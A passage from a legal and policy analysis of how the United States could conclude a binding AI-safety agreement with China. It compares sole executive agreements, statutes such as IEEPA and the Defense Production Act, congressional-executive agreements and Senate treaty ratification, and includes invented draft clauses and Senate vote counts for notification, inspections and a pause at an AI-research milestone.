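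An AI agreement with China would therefore fit with the department's recent agreements. But these examples show what government lawyers are willing to approve, and judges have said little about the limits of this power, partly because few people can get such a case heard. When opponents of NAFTA argued that it should have been a treaty, a federal appeals court treated this as a political question and declined to answer it. A developer ordered to stop a training run would have a much better chance of a hearing, because it could challenge the order itself and show that it was losing money.

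### Promising what existing law already allows

A president has stronger legal authority if he promises only what statutes already let him do. *Executive Agreements Plus* (Bodansky and Spiro, 2016) argues that such agreements form a category between sole and congressional-executive agreements, because Congress has supported them without specifically authorizing them. As Mulligan summarizes the theory, the president must already have the domestic power to carry out the agreement, the agreement must require no change in US law, and Congress must not have expressly opposed it.

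The United States, for example, joined the Minamata Convention on Mercury in November 2013 without a vote in either the Senate or the House. The State Department said the country could meet its obligations under "existing legislative and regulatory authority" (quoted in Opinio Juris, *Doesn't the U.S. Senate Care about Mercury?*, 2013). Yang (2015) writes in *The Minamata Convention on Mercury and the Future of Multilateral Environmental Agreements* that this existing authority was largely why the United States could use an executive agreement. Joining the convention ended decades in which the country had failed to adopt multilateral environmental agreements.

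The Opinio Juris post asked which statutes had authorized the United States to join, because the department had not named any. A law that lets an agency restrict mercury at home does not obviously let the president promise other governments that the restrictions will stay. Critics of Bodansky and Spiro's category similarly want the authority to make the agreement itself to come from the Constitution, a treaty or an act of Congress.

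*Executive Agreements Relying on Implied Statutory Authority* (Wirth, 2021) describes these agreements as based on federal statutes that do not expressly mention international agreements. Wirth noted that the government had used this approach before, especially for air pollution. The draft restatement in The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments* also accepts that authorization can be implicit. American Law Institute members approved the draft at their 2026 annual meeting, according to the institute's *The Foreign Relations Law of the United States (Phase II)*.

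The government still relies on statutes in this way. The Congressional Research Service found that the State Department cited an existing treaty and a law that provided the money for a recent agreement to pay Canada for flood protection on the Columbia River. The theory would support an AI agreement only if an existing statute let the president carry out the three duties.

### Three statutes that might carry AI duties

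**Export controls.** Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can restrict exports of goods, software and technology. It could stop a company from sending advanced chips or a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to China. The Act gives the department no obvious power over a US company that trains a model in Texas for American customers. The Act could also complicate inspections. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so the government might have to license what Chinese inspectors see.

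The **Defense Production Act** of 1950 is more useful for notification. It lets the president demand information from companies and inspect their premises where this is necessary to administer the Act. Biden used it in October 2023 to order developers to report very large training runs. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but a president could issue a similar one requiring developers to report the milestone. The Act limits disclosure of information that companies provide in confidence, so the notice to Beijing might have to leave out technical details.

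The inspection power would let US officials into a data centre, but it does not mention foreign inspectors. For the pause, a lawyer might argue that the president could use his power to allocate materials and facilities for national defence to move computing capacity away from a training run. That would be a considerable stretch, since Congress wrote the Act mainly to get things produced. Most of the Act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them.

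**Emergency economic powers.** IEEPA comes closest to letting the president order the pause. After declaring a national emergency, he may "prevent or prohibit" many uses of property. But the threat must come largely from outside the United States, and a foreign country or national must have an interest in the property. A milestone that a US developer reaches in its own laboratory fits these conditions poorly. Government lawyers could point to the developer's foreign investors or argue that the real threat was Chinese AI, but the second argument would be awkward in defence of an agreement with China.

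### What the tariff ruling means for a pause

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court rejected the tariffs that Trump had imposed under IEEPA, holding by six votes to three that the power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to tax them. The decision leaves room for a pause in one respect, because IEEPA never mentions tariffs but does mention prohibiting the use of property.

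But in the same ruling, Chief Justice John Roberts and two other justices relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before the government claims a power of vast economic and political importance. They declined to make an exception for emergency statutes. Roberts cited earlier uses of the doctrine, including one in which the Court refused to read a law on "safe and healthful working conditions" as allowing a vaccine mandate for 84 million Americans. A judge could easily take the same view of a president who used a sanctions law to halt AI development.

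The government also asked for a foreign affairs exception to the doctrine. Roberts rejected it for tariffs, which the Constitution leaves to Congress in peacetime, but did not decide how the doctrine applies to other powers that affect foreign relations. The three dissenters favoured the exception. The remaining three justices did not use the doctrine because they thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough to decide the case. There was therefore no majority for applying the doctrine to something like an AI pause, or for exempting it. A president who won over all three dissenters would still need two more votes on that Court.

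The government had cited *Dames & Moore* in support of the tariffs. Roberts called that decision "exceedingly narrow" and pointed out that even there the justices had found that IEEPA did not authorize the suspension of claims. Resting a pause on that precedent would now be risky.

Congress can still give the president the power. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a law that lets a federal agency set the charges that pay for telephone and internet subsidies. A president who relies on older statutes has the harder task of showing that Congress meant them to cover something it probably never considered.

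### The worked example as a sole executive agreement

The president could probably bind the United States to notify China, because the duty falls on the government itself and sending the notice is ordinary diplomacy. Officials may depend on the developer to tell them about the milestone, so the 72 hours should run from when the government learns of it. An order under the Defense Production Act could help by requiring developers to report the milestone promptly.

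The president probably could not promise inspections of private data centres. Between 1882 and 1896, the United States and Mexico made agreements that let each side's forces cross the border in pursuit of Native Americans. In a later case, the Supreme Court commented that the president's military powers probably let him admit foreign troops, according to Justia, but doubted that this power extended to arresting deserters from foreign ships without legislation. Similarly, the president may be able to let Chinese inspectors into the country but not to make a company admit them. As with a political commitment, he could still offer private sites whose owners agree, and he could add government-owned sites.

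The pause is the least suitable for this form. Outside the government's own training runs, the president would need a statute, and the existing ones are a weak basis for stopping a US company's work. A cautious lawyer might therefore make only part of the document binding:

> When the government of a Party learns that a developer under its authority has an AI that has passed an agreed milestone in automating AI research, that Party:
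>
> 1. shall notify the other Party within 72 hours;
> 2. shall, within 30 days, admit inspectors to named data centres that it owns or whose owners have consented in writing; and
> 3. intends, without legal obligation, to seek a pause in training runs above an agreed compute limit until the Parties complete a joint review.

China might well refuse this text, since the pause is the part it would most want to rely on. The president could sign the original wording instead, but that could leave the United States with a duty it had no legal power to perform. Under the Vienna Convention, a country can escape an agreement on the ground that its leader lacked authority only if consenting to it obviously violated a fundamentally important rule of the country's own law. The limits of a US president's power over AI are far from obvious, so China could reasonably insist that the promise was binding.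 The president would then have to ask Congress for the power to keep it.

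## Agreements authorized or approved by Congress

If the pause were made as a congressional-executive agreement, one act of Congress could approve the promise to China and give officials the legal power to keep it. Congress could grant that power because it can regulate AI companies under its authority over interstate and foreign commerce.

### Before or after the negotiation

Congress can authorize an agreement in advance, approve it afterwards, or do both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023). When it does both, it authorizes officials to negotiate and sign the agreement but keeps the final vote.

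Some laws that authorize agreements in advance leave almost everything to the president. The Foreign Assistance Act, for example, lets the president supply military aid on whatever terms he thinks will strengthen US security and world peace. Others, such as the CLOUD Act, set detailed criteria. Advance authorization lets the president move quickly, but members of Congress vote without seeing the agreement. If they vote afterwards, they can judge the actual text, but the president has to negotiate without knowing whether Congress will approve it, and a negotiating partner such as China knows that too.

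Congress authorizes or approves an agreement by passing an ordinary act, which takes a simple majority in each chamber. In the House, that is 218 votes if all 435 members vote. In practice, Senate supporters usually need 60 votes to end debate before the final vote. A treaty needs two-thirds of the senators present, which is 67 votes if all 100 attend and 60 if 90 do. Absences don't lower the 60 votes needed to end debate, so they can narrow the gap between the two thresholds.

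The bigger advantage of a congressional-executive agreement is that supporters have to win votes in Congress only once, with a House majority and 60 senators. A treaty that required a pause by private companies would probably need implementing legislation as well. Its supporters would have to find 67 senators for the treaty, then a House majority and 60 senators for the statute.

Congress can also pass a statute that limits debate on a later agreement, so that 51 senators, or 50 and the vice president, can approve it. The statute itself normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, but supporters can seek those votes before there is a particular deal for opponents to attack.

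Other statutes let an agreement take effect unless Congress objects, which helps the president much more. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision without giving the president a chance to veto its action. Opponents of an agreement must therefore pass a joint resolution and, if the president vetoes it, override the veto with two-thirds of both houses. If all 100 senators vote, the president needs only 34 of them to preserve the agreement, whereas a treaty needs 67 to pass.

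### Four models for an AI statute

Congress has already used several versions of these procedures, including for agreements with rival nuclear powers.

| Model | Time for review | If Congress does nothing | How Congress can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cooperation (section 123) | 90 days of continuous session: 30 for consultation, then 60 | It can take effect, unless the president has waived a required term | Joint resolution of disapproval |
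| Data access (CLOUD Act) | 180 days | It can take effect | Joint resolution of disapproval |
| Trade (2015 fast-track law) | Up to 90 session days after the bill's introduction | It cannot take effect | Vote the bill down or withdraw the fast procedure |
| Strategic arms (1972) | No fixed period; about four months from signature to approval | It could not take effect | Refuse to pass the joint resolution |

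**Nuclear cooperation.** Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act governs the agreements the United States needs before its companies can export reactors and nuclear fuel. The State Department negotiates them with the Energy Department's help and consent. The law lists nine guarantees to obtain from the other country, including a promise not to use the exports for weapons, though some apply only to countries without nuclear weapons. The president must then find in writing that the agreement will not pose an unreasonable risk to US defence and security, and send it to Congress. If he waives a guarantee, Congress must vote to approve the agreement. Congress did this in 2008 for the agreement with India, which needed a waiver because India keeps its military nuclear sites outside international inspection.

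An AI statute could copy this review process. An agreement with all the terms on Congress's list would take effect after a waiting period, and an agreement missing any of those terms would need a vote.

The United States used section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act for a nuclear cooperation agreement with China in 1985. It provided for visits to check how China used US exports but left the arrangements for those visits for later. Congress approved the agreement on condition that, before any exports, the president certify, among other things, that the arrangements would work. No president did so until 1998. If negotiators leave the details of AI inspections for later, they could also end up with an agreement that is in force but cannot be used.

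**Data access.** CLOUD Act agreements let each country's police request data directly from companies in the other. The attorney general, with the secretary of state's consent, must certify that the partner's laws protect privacy and civil liberties and that the agreement contains the required safeguards. The 180-day wait begins when Congress is notified of the certification, which the attorney general must review every five years. The first agreement, signed with Britain in October 2019, took three years to take effect, even though Congress had authorized such agreements in advance.

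The Act's change to domestic law is the part useful for AI. It removed the US legal bar that had stopped companies from answering a partner's requests, but did not itself compel them to answer. An AI statute could similarly remove export-control and confidentiality rules that would hinder inspections, but it would also have to compel facility owners to admit inspectors. The test for partners would need to change because China could not plausibly meet a standard based on civil liberties. Congress would have to require equal duties and checks on compliance instead.

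**Trade.** Fast-track laws combine advance authority with a final vote. Under the 2015 version, which covered agreements signed before July 2021, the president had to:

- notify Congress 90 days before starting talks;
- notify it again 90 days before signing;
- publish the text 60 days before signing; and
- send Congress a bill that approved the agreement and made the necessary changes to US law.

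If the president followed the rules, both houses had to vote on the bill after limited debate and without amending it. China would value the ban on amendments because it would stop senators from rewriting terms that China had already accepted. But either house can change its own rules. In April 2008 the House suspended the timetable for an agreement with Colombia, and Congress did not approve the agreement until 2011.

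**Strategic arms.** The agreement closest in subject to an AI commitment is the interim agreement that Richard Nixon signed with the Soviet Union in May 1972. It froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years while the two sides negotiated a more permanent agreement. Nixon asked both houses for approval, and they gave it by joint resolution that September. No special procedure limited the Senate's debate, and Senator Henry Jackson used the debate to add a request to the resolution that any future treaty not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union.

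The agreement is good evidence that Congress can approve arms limits with a rival by statute. It offers little guidance on how to control companies, because the US government owned the missiles.

### The arms control statute

Nixon needed congressional approval partly because the Arms Control and Disarmament Act requires a treaty or further legislation for militarily significant limits on US forces or armaments. The provision, still in force at 22 U.S.C. 2573, applies to any action, under that law or any other, that would "obligate" the United States to accept such limits.

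Whether this covers a limit on AI training depends largely on who does the training. If the Pentagon trains a model to select targets or control drones, lawyers could reasonably call the model an armament or part of one. A cap that kept the Pentagon from building a better version might well be militarily significant. The duty would not start until the milestone, but that probably makes no difference, since the United States would have bound itself when the agreement entered into force.

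The provision is harder to apply to a commercial developer's model, which does not belong to the armed forces and may be used mostly for civilian tasks such as writing emails. Opponents could reply that the military buys AI from the same developers, so a cap on their training also limits what the armed forces can have. But that reading would extend the provision to limits on almost any industry that supplies the Pentagon, including shipbuilding and satellites, and a court would probably want clearer wording before accepting it.

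A president acting alone might avoid the provision in two ways. The first is to make a political commitment, which does not "obligate" the country in law. For example, when the 1972 agreement expired in 1977, the two governments separately declared that they intended to keep to it during further talks. The second is to argue that a sole executive agreement rests on the Constitution and so is not action under any "act". This argument is weaker, because Congress listed the routes it would accept and did not include sole executive agreements.

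The statute that authorizes a congressional-executive agreement can also serve as any further legislation the agreement requires. Its drafters should say so expressly. They should not avoid the issue by exempting the Pentagon, because China would have little reason to accept a pause that left out military training runs.

### Can a statute replace a treaty?

Some lawyers think an agreement this important would have to be a treaty even if Congress authorized or approved it. Scholars have argued since at least the 1940s over whether treaties and congressional-executive agreements are interchangeable.

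In *Treaties' End*, Hathaway (2008) argues that nearly every agreement now submitted to the Senate as a treaty should instead go to both houses for approval. She argues that this would be more democratic because it includes the House, and would make it harder for a small minority to block an agreement. She also thinks it would make US promises more reliable, since Congress can approve an agreement and change domestic law in one act. She compares the Law of the Sea Convention, which had awaited Senate approval since 1994, with a 2006 trade agreement with Peru, which both houses approved within two years.

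Hathaway considered an agreement equivalent to a treaty only if Congress approved it after negotiation, not if Congress only authorized it in advance. Her argument would therefore apply to an AI agreement only if Congress approved the final text, as in the trade and 1972 models.

The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe made the best-known argument against using these agreements in place of treaties in the 1990s. The Constitution sets out one way to make treaties, and he thought that letting a simple majority in each house approve the same commitments would leave the Senate's two-thirds rule with no purpose. The rule also protects smaller states, since every state has two senators. Bruce Ackerman and David Golove argued that the president, Congress and the public had accepted such agreements as an alternative to treaties in the 1940s, and that decades of practice had made them constitutional.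 John Yoo took a middle position, arguing that Congress can approve agreements on subjects it could regulate anyway, such as commerce, but that other subjects need a treaty.

Practice does not fully support either camp. Hathaway found that the United States nearly always uses treaties for human rights, uses agreements approved by Congress for most trade deals, and uses both for investment. She found no principle that explained the pattern and attributed it to history.

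It is unclear where an AI agreement fits in that history. Because the pause regulates companies, it resembles a commercial agreement, which on Yoo's view Congress could approve. But it would also restrain a rival's military potential. Louis Henkin, a leading scholar of foreign relations law whom Hathaway cites, generally accepted interchangeability but warned that doubts might arise over a major alliance or disarmament agreement. The 1972 vote is the best response to that warning, but it is more than fifty years old. The Senate has since insisted on treaties for arms limits, which would be a political obstacle before it was a legal one.

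The courts have not settled which agreements must be treaties. Congress approved NAFTA in 1993 by 234 votes to 200 in the House and 61 to 38 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds Senate vote a treaty requires. A group of manufacturers and a labour union sued, arguing that NAFTA was invalid because it had not been approved as a treaty. A federal trial court in Alabama upheld NAFTA, but in 2001 an appeals court threw out that ruling and declined to decide the question. It reasoned that the Constitution gives no test for which agreements must be treaties and that a court's answer could disrupt foreign relations.

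The appeals court confined its decision to commercial agreements like NAFTA, so another court could treat an AI agreement differently. Even so, a developer might gain little from successfully challenging the agreement. If Congress has ordered the pause by statute, the statute binds the developer as domestic law, whether or not the agreement with China is valid. The developer would have a better case if the statute applied only while a valid agreement was in force.

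### What the AI bills say about agreements

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines domestic limits with diplomacy. The bill would require a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* also lists export controls and coordination with allies. Neither account mentions authority to conclude an agreement or a way for Congress to review one.

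The domestic ban could still make an agreement easier. If US law already prohibited superintelligence, a president could promise other countries to prohibit it without asking for new powers, much as the United States did with mercury.

A law ordering the president to pursue agreements is legally weaker than one permitting him to make them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argues that Congress can intrude on the president's powers if it dictates the timing, scope or aims of negotiations. One appeals court refused to enforce a law that told the secretary of state to negotiate over sea turtles. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, so he would probably use the office's argument against an order to negotiate on AI.

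The bill also goes further than the worked example. One of the traits it would ban is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The example's duties begin at close to the same milestone, but they only require a government to report, inspect and pause around such a system. The sponsors have said that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI, so if Congress used their description in an agreement with China, the duties might start on the first day.

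*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate pause on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would last until the new department had its staff and rules in place, regardless of what China did. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. A statute that imposed a pause only under an agreement binding both the United States and China would meet much of that objection.

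Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly building better AI) for the next Congress, and thinks some Republicans might support it.

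Among other proposals, a draft AI bill from Senator Blackburn's office has a section on international coalitions for innovation and technical standards. H.R. 6996, as summarized in Congress Docket's *To facilitate the export of United States artificial intelligence systems*, would make it US policy to maintain American dominance in AI and counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. That policy would be in tension with a promise to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, has called for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards".

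### A statute for the worked example

A statute that authorized all three duties could be fairly short. The following clauses are invented, like the agreement itself:

> 1. The president may conclude an agreement with China on AI notification, inspections and pauses if both countries accept the same duties and the same compute limit.
> 2. The agreement may enter into force only after Congress approves the signed text by joint resolution. Each house shall vote within 60 session days of receiving the text, without amendments and after no more than 20 hours of debate.
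> 3. A developer whose AI passes the agreed milestone shall report this to the secretary of commerce within 24 hours. The secretary may give China the information that the agreement requires.
> 4. The owner of a data centre named under the agreement shall admit US officials and the Chinese inspectors they accompany. The inspectors may see only what the agreement lists, and the owner needs no export licence to show it to them.
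> 5. When the president finds that a US developer's AI has passed the milestone, the secretary shall order all developers under US authority to pause training runs above the agreed compute limit until the joint review ends.
> 6. Clause 5 also applies to the armed forces. This Act and the joint resolution together authorize this limit on the armed forces for the purposes of 22 U.S.C. 2573.

The second clause follows the trade model, in which Congress votes on the final agreement. The Section 123 model would be faster, but a final vote would bring the agreement within Hathaway's argument and make it harder for a court to say that Congress had never authorized something so important. The delay would also matter less because the duties are conditional, so Congress could vote years before anyone reached the milestone.

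If Congress wanted to vote only once, it could attach to the statute a model text as complete as the one Scher and colleagues drafted, and approve in advance any agreement that matched it.

If a developer reports on time, the reporting clause gives officials two days to check the report before the 72 hours run out. The inspection clause gives the president power over owners that he lacks on his own.

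Congress would probably find the pause hardest to accept. Under the worked example, only the country whose developer passes the milestone has to pause. If an American company passed it first, its US rivals would also have to stop while Chinese developers kept training, and Beijing could prolong this by delaying the joint review. Members would want a time limit, perhaps 90 days. But if the limit were only in the statute, the president's power to order the pause would expire while the US obligation to China continued, so the agreement has to include the limit too.

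The same problem arises with an expiry date for the whole statute. Congress often sets one so that it can reconsider, and the Congressional Research Service lists this among Congress's tools for overseeing agreements, along with periodic certifications and control of funding. An expiry date makes sense for AI because the technology may look very different in five years. The agreement should then end on the same day as the statute, or the United States would still be obliged to China to carry out a pause that no official could order.

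## Getting two-thirds of the Senate for an AI treaty

If all 100 senators vote, 34 can defeat an Article II treaty. But most treaties that fail never reach a vote, because the president does not send them to the Senate, the Foreign Relations Committee does not take them up, or Senate leaders prefer to spend the time on other business.

### From signature to ratification

After the United States signs a treaty, the State Department prepares a package for the president to send to the Senate. It contains the treaty's text, a message from the president asking for consent and a report from the secretary of state. In the report, the department usually explains what each article requires and whether Congress must pass a law to carry it out. For the US–China example, the department would have to explain who decides that an AI has passed the milestone and what legal power officials have to stop a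 training run.

Officials have to be careful with this analysis because senators rely on it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration tried to reinterpret the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and many senators thought the new interpretation contradicted what the Senate had heard when it approved the treaty. When the Senate consented to a new missile treaty in 1988, it added a condition that the president could not abandon the interpretation the two branches shared at the time of the vote.

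Every treaty goes first to the Foreign Relations Committee, whose chair decides whether to hold hearings, with no deadline. If the committee supports the treaty, it sends the full Senate a report and a draft resolution of advice and consent, which is what senators vote on. They can change the resolution by simple majority and need two-thirds only for the final vote. As with a bill, supporters may first need 60 votes to end debate.

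Routine treaties usually avoid all this because Senate leaders pass them in batches by unanimous consent. This is quick, but a single senator can hold up a treaty by objecting.

Even after the Senate consents to a treaty, the president can refuse to ratify it if he dislikes the conditions the Senate attached. He also normally waits for Congress to pass any implementing legislation. In September 2008 the Senate approved two agreements on nuclear terrorism, but Congress did not pass the criminal laws they required until 2015, and the United States ratified them only then. A treaty containing an AI pause could win 67 votes and then wait just as long for ratification.

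Unlike a bill, a treaty does not expire at the end of a Congress. It goes back to the committee, which has to start again. A labour convention that Harry Truman sent to the Senate in 1949 is still pending there.

### Reservations and conditions

The Senate rarely rewrites a treaty's text. It adds statements to its resolution instead:

- A **reservation** changes or limits what the United States is agreeing to do.
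- An **understanding** sets out how the United States reads an unclear provision.
- A **declaration** states a position, often that the treaty is not self-executing.
- A **condition** requires something of the president, such as a report to Congress or a certification before he ratifies.

Senators use these labels loosely, and the effect of a statement depends on its content.

The best precedent for AI is the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it lets international inspectors into private companies. The Senate attached 28 conditions when it approved the convention in 1997. One required officials to get a search warrant if an owner refused to admit inspectors, and the warrant had to be a criminal one based on probable cause if another country had requested the inspection. Another condition barred sending samples collected in the United States to foreign laboratories. Critics warned that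 other governments would copy that restriction, which would make cheating harder to prove everywhere. An AI treaty would face the same problem if senators prohibited inspectors from taking computer logs out of the country, since China would surely impose a similar ban.

In a treaty between two countries, a reservation amounts to a new offer. In 1978, for example, the Senate added a condition to a Panama Canal treaty, claiming a US right to use force in Panama to keep the canal open. The Panamanian government nearly rejected the treaty over it, and senators had to add language to a second treaty to soften the condition's effect.

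A resolution on the worked example might look like this invented one:

> The Senate advises and consents to the ratification of the agreement, subject to the following:
>
> 1. Reservation: neither country has a duty to continue a pause for more than 90 days.
> 2. Understanding: inspectors have no right to see or copy model weights.
> 3. Declaration: the agreement is not self-executing.
> 4. Condition: before ratifying, the president shall certify that US intelligence agencies can detect when a Chinese developer's AI passes the milestone, and that Congress has passed the laws needed for inspections and the pause.

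China would have to accept the reservation and would probably want to negotiate over the understanding. The other two clauses concern only the United States, but the certification could still stop the treaty. Automated AI research happens on a company's computers, so intelligence agencies may not be able to promise that they would notice it. Opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention tried a similar condition in 1997, which would have required the president to first certify high confidence in detecting significant violations. Supporters voted to strike it, which took only a simple majority.

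### Five votes

The following treaties show how differently the process can go.

| Treaty | Signed | Sent to the Senate | Final vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | November 1993 | 24 April 1997 | Approved, 74–26 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | September 1996 | September 1997 | 13 October 1999 | Rejected, 48–51 |
| Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities | July 2009 | May 2012 | 4 December 2012 | Rejected, 61–38 |
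| New START (US–Russian nuclear limits) | April 2010 | May 2010 | 22 December 2010 | Approved, 71–26 |
| Tax treaty with Chile | February 2010 | May 2012 | 22 June 2023 | Approved, 95–2 |

The **Chemical Weapons Convention** nearly failed in the Senate. Senate leaders cancelled a vote in September 1996 after Bob Dole, then the Republican candidate for president, came out against it. The Clinton administration then spent months negotiating conditions for approval with Republicans, 29 of whom voted for the convention. A deadline helped, because the convention was about to enter into force without the United States, and American chemical companies would then have faced trade restrictions.

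The test ban treaty sat in committee for two years while the chair, Jesse Helms, refused to hold hearings. Democrats demanded a vote, and in the autumn of 1999 Republican leaders suddenly offered one, when opponents already had enough votes to defeat the treaty. A bipartisan group of 62 senators asked for a delay, but a few opponents blocked it. Only four Republicans voted for the treaty.

The disability convention was modelled partly on existing American law, and the Obama administration said it would require no new legislation. Opponents feared that a United Nations committee would interfere with parents who homeschool their children. Before the vote, 36 Republican senators had also pledged to oppose any treaty brought up between the November election and the new Congress, which was enough to defeat the convention.

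**New START** reached a vote in under nine months. The Obama administration planned to spend more than $80 billion over ten years on modernizing the nuclear weapons complex, which mattered a great deal to skeptical Republicans. Military leaders and several Republican former secretaries of state supported the treaty, and thirteen Republican senators voted for it.

The tax treaty with Chile took more than thirteen years, although almost nobody opposed it. Senator Rand Paul objected to the exchange of financial information under tax treaties, so Senate leaders could not get them approved by unanimous consent. US tax law had changed by the time the Senate voted, so the Senate added two reservations, which Chile then had to accept.

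The Senate can also approve a treaty quickly. In 2022 it approved Finland's and Sweden's membership of NATO by 95 votes to 1, four weeks after the signing. The same year it approved the Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of greenhouse gases used in refrigeration, by 69 to 27. Manufacturers wanted the amendment because it helped them sell replacement products abroad, and 21 Republicans voted for it.

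### Treaties without a vote

The Senate has voted down only about twenty treaties in its history. Many more have stopped earlier, and the reasons differ.

Some treaties never reach the Senate. In July 1997, senators voted 95–0 for a resolution opposing any climate agreement that bound the United States but not developing countries. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol the next year anyway, and no president sent it to the Senate. A similar resolution opposing any AI treaty that didn't also bind China could stop a treaty before negotiators had drafted it.

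Senate leaders never brought some other treaties to a vote, even after the Foreign Relations Committee approved them. The committee approved the United Nations convention on discrimination against women in 1994 and 2002, and the Law of the Sea Convention in 2004 and 2007. When a treaty has majority support but perhaps not two-thirds, a vote takes up days of debate and may end in a public defeat.

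Presidents have responded by sending the Senate fewer treaties. George W. Bush sent roughly a hundred in eight years, and Barack Obama sent 38 in the same length of time. Donald Trump, in his first term, and Joe Biden each sent fewer per year than Obama.

### What predicts approval and delay

Political scientists have found that both ideology and the Senate's timetable affect how treaties fare. *Policymaking through Advice and Consent* (Auerswald and Maltzman 2003) examined nearly 800 treaties that the Senate considered between 1947 and 2000. The Senate was more likely to attach reservations when the senators whose votes decided the outcome were ideologically far from the president, and when the treaty dealt with important subjects such as security. *The Domestic Politics of US Treaty Ratification* (Peake 2017) studied bilateral treaties from 1949 to 2012 and found that polarization had slowed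 even minor ones.

*An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (Kelley and Pevehouse 2015) argues that treaties compete with bills for the Senate's time, so a president who is well placed to pass bills has reason to leave treaties aside. The paper's data, from 1967 to 2008, broadly support this.

Judging by the first two studies, an AI treaty with China seems to have poor prospects. It would concern security, divide senators ideologically, and probably attract a long list of conditions. The third study gives slightly more hope. From January 2027 Trump will face a Congress controlled by Democrats and may be unable to pass much legislation, so he would give up less of it by pursuing a treaty. But the Democratic leader will control the Senate's timetable and has his own bills to pass.

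These studies provide little evidence about how the Senate would vote on an AI treaty, because it has voted on few major arms agreements. Approval rates are also misleading, since presidents tend to hold back treaties they expect the Senate to reject.

### The AI convention the United States has already signed

The United States has signed one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights. The Biden administration signed it in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the United States had not ratified it by October 2026.

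The convention requires governments to keep their own use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each country can either apply the convention's rules or address the risks by other suitable means, an option American negotiators had wanted. Countries need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and the convention does not limit training AI systems.

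Biden does not appear to have sent the convention to the Senate before he left office in January 2025, and there is no sign that Trump has since. Neither administration seems to have said whether it considered the convention an Article II treaty or an executive agreement. The text allows countries to join by "ratification, acceptance or approval", which suits either form. For example, the United States joined the Minamata Convention as an executive agreement by "acceptance".

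Biden had only four months left in office after signing, and Trump has shown little interest in international rules on AI, so the two-thirds rule is not to blame for the delay.

### Counting to 67

On 23 September 2026, the day before Xi Jinping's summit with Trump in Washington, seventeen Democratic senators wrote to Trump asking him to seek a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use advanced AI models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. The senators called for "technological verification" of whatever the two governments agreed, and asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development. Senator Chris Van Hollen led the letter, and the signers compared the task to nuclear negotiations with the Soviet Union, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

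The letter is the clearest support in the Senate for something like the worked example. But its seventeen signers are fifty short of 67, even if all of them are still in office in January. The signers also do not seem to have specified a treaty, and asking a president to consider a pause does not commit a senator to vote for one.

The November elections improved the chances of reaching two-thirds. Democrats gained nine seats and will have a caucus of 56 in the new Senate (Altimari and Lesniewski 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*). The caucus includes two senators who are not formally Democrats (Hanson 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). Republicans will have the other 44 seats.

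| | Votes | Still needed for 67 |
|---|---|---|
| Signers of the September letter | 17 | 50 |
| The whole Democratic caucus | 56 | 11 |
| The Democratic caucus, if five members vote no | 51 | 16 |

Eleven Republicans would be a quarter of the party's senators. Winning that many looks possible because thirteen of the 42 Republicans joined a Democratic caucus of 58 to approve New START. The Foreign Relations Committee should also be friendlier than it was under Helms, because Democrats will chair it. Van Hollen and Tammy Duckworth, who both signed the letter, were among the committee's Democrats behind a statement on the May 2026 Beijing summit.

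The 56 Democrats might not all vote yes. Trump would be negotiating the treaty, at least until January 2029, and many Democrats distrust his dealings with Xi. During the September summit, Senator Ron Wyden accused him of "giving away the store to China", according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026). Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, has pressed for tighter limits on China's access to AI chips. Tighter limits are compatible with a treaty, but China might make looser chip controls a condition of signing.

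### What Republican senators want

Senator Jim Banks of Indiana has written the most detailed Republican case against such a treaty. In a letter to senior officials, which his office released as *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026), he criticized proposals for a "grand bargain" or arms control with China. He argued that China has a long record of breaking its commitments and that an AI deal would be harder to monitor than a nuclear one.

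Banks also discussed almost exactly the milestone used in the worked example. He thinks AI that outperforms people at AI research could lead to rapid, self-reinforcing progress, and concludes that "America must reach this threshold before the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). Supporters of the treaty want developers to stop at the milestone because of the same danger that makes Banks want to hurry. Under the example, an American developer that got there first would have to pause, which would give up much of the advantage he wants.

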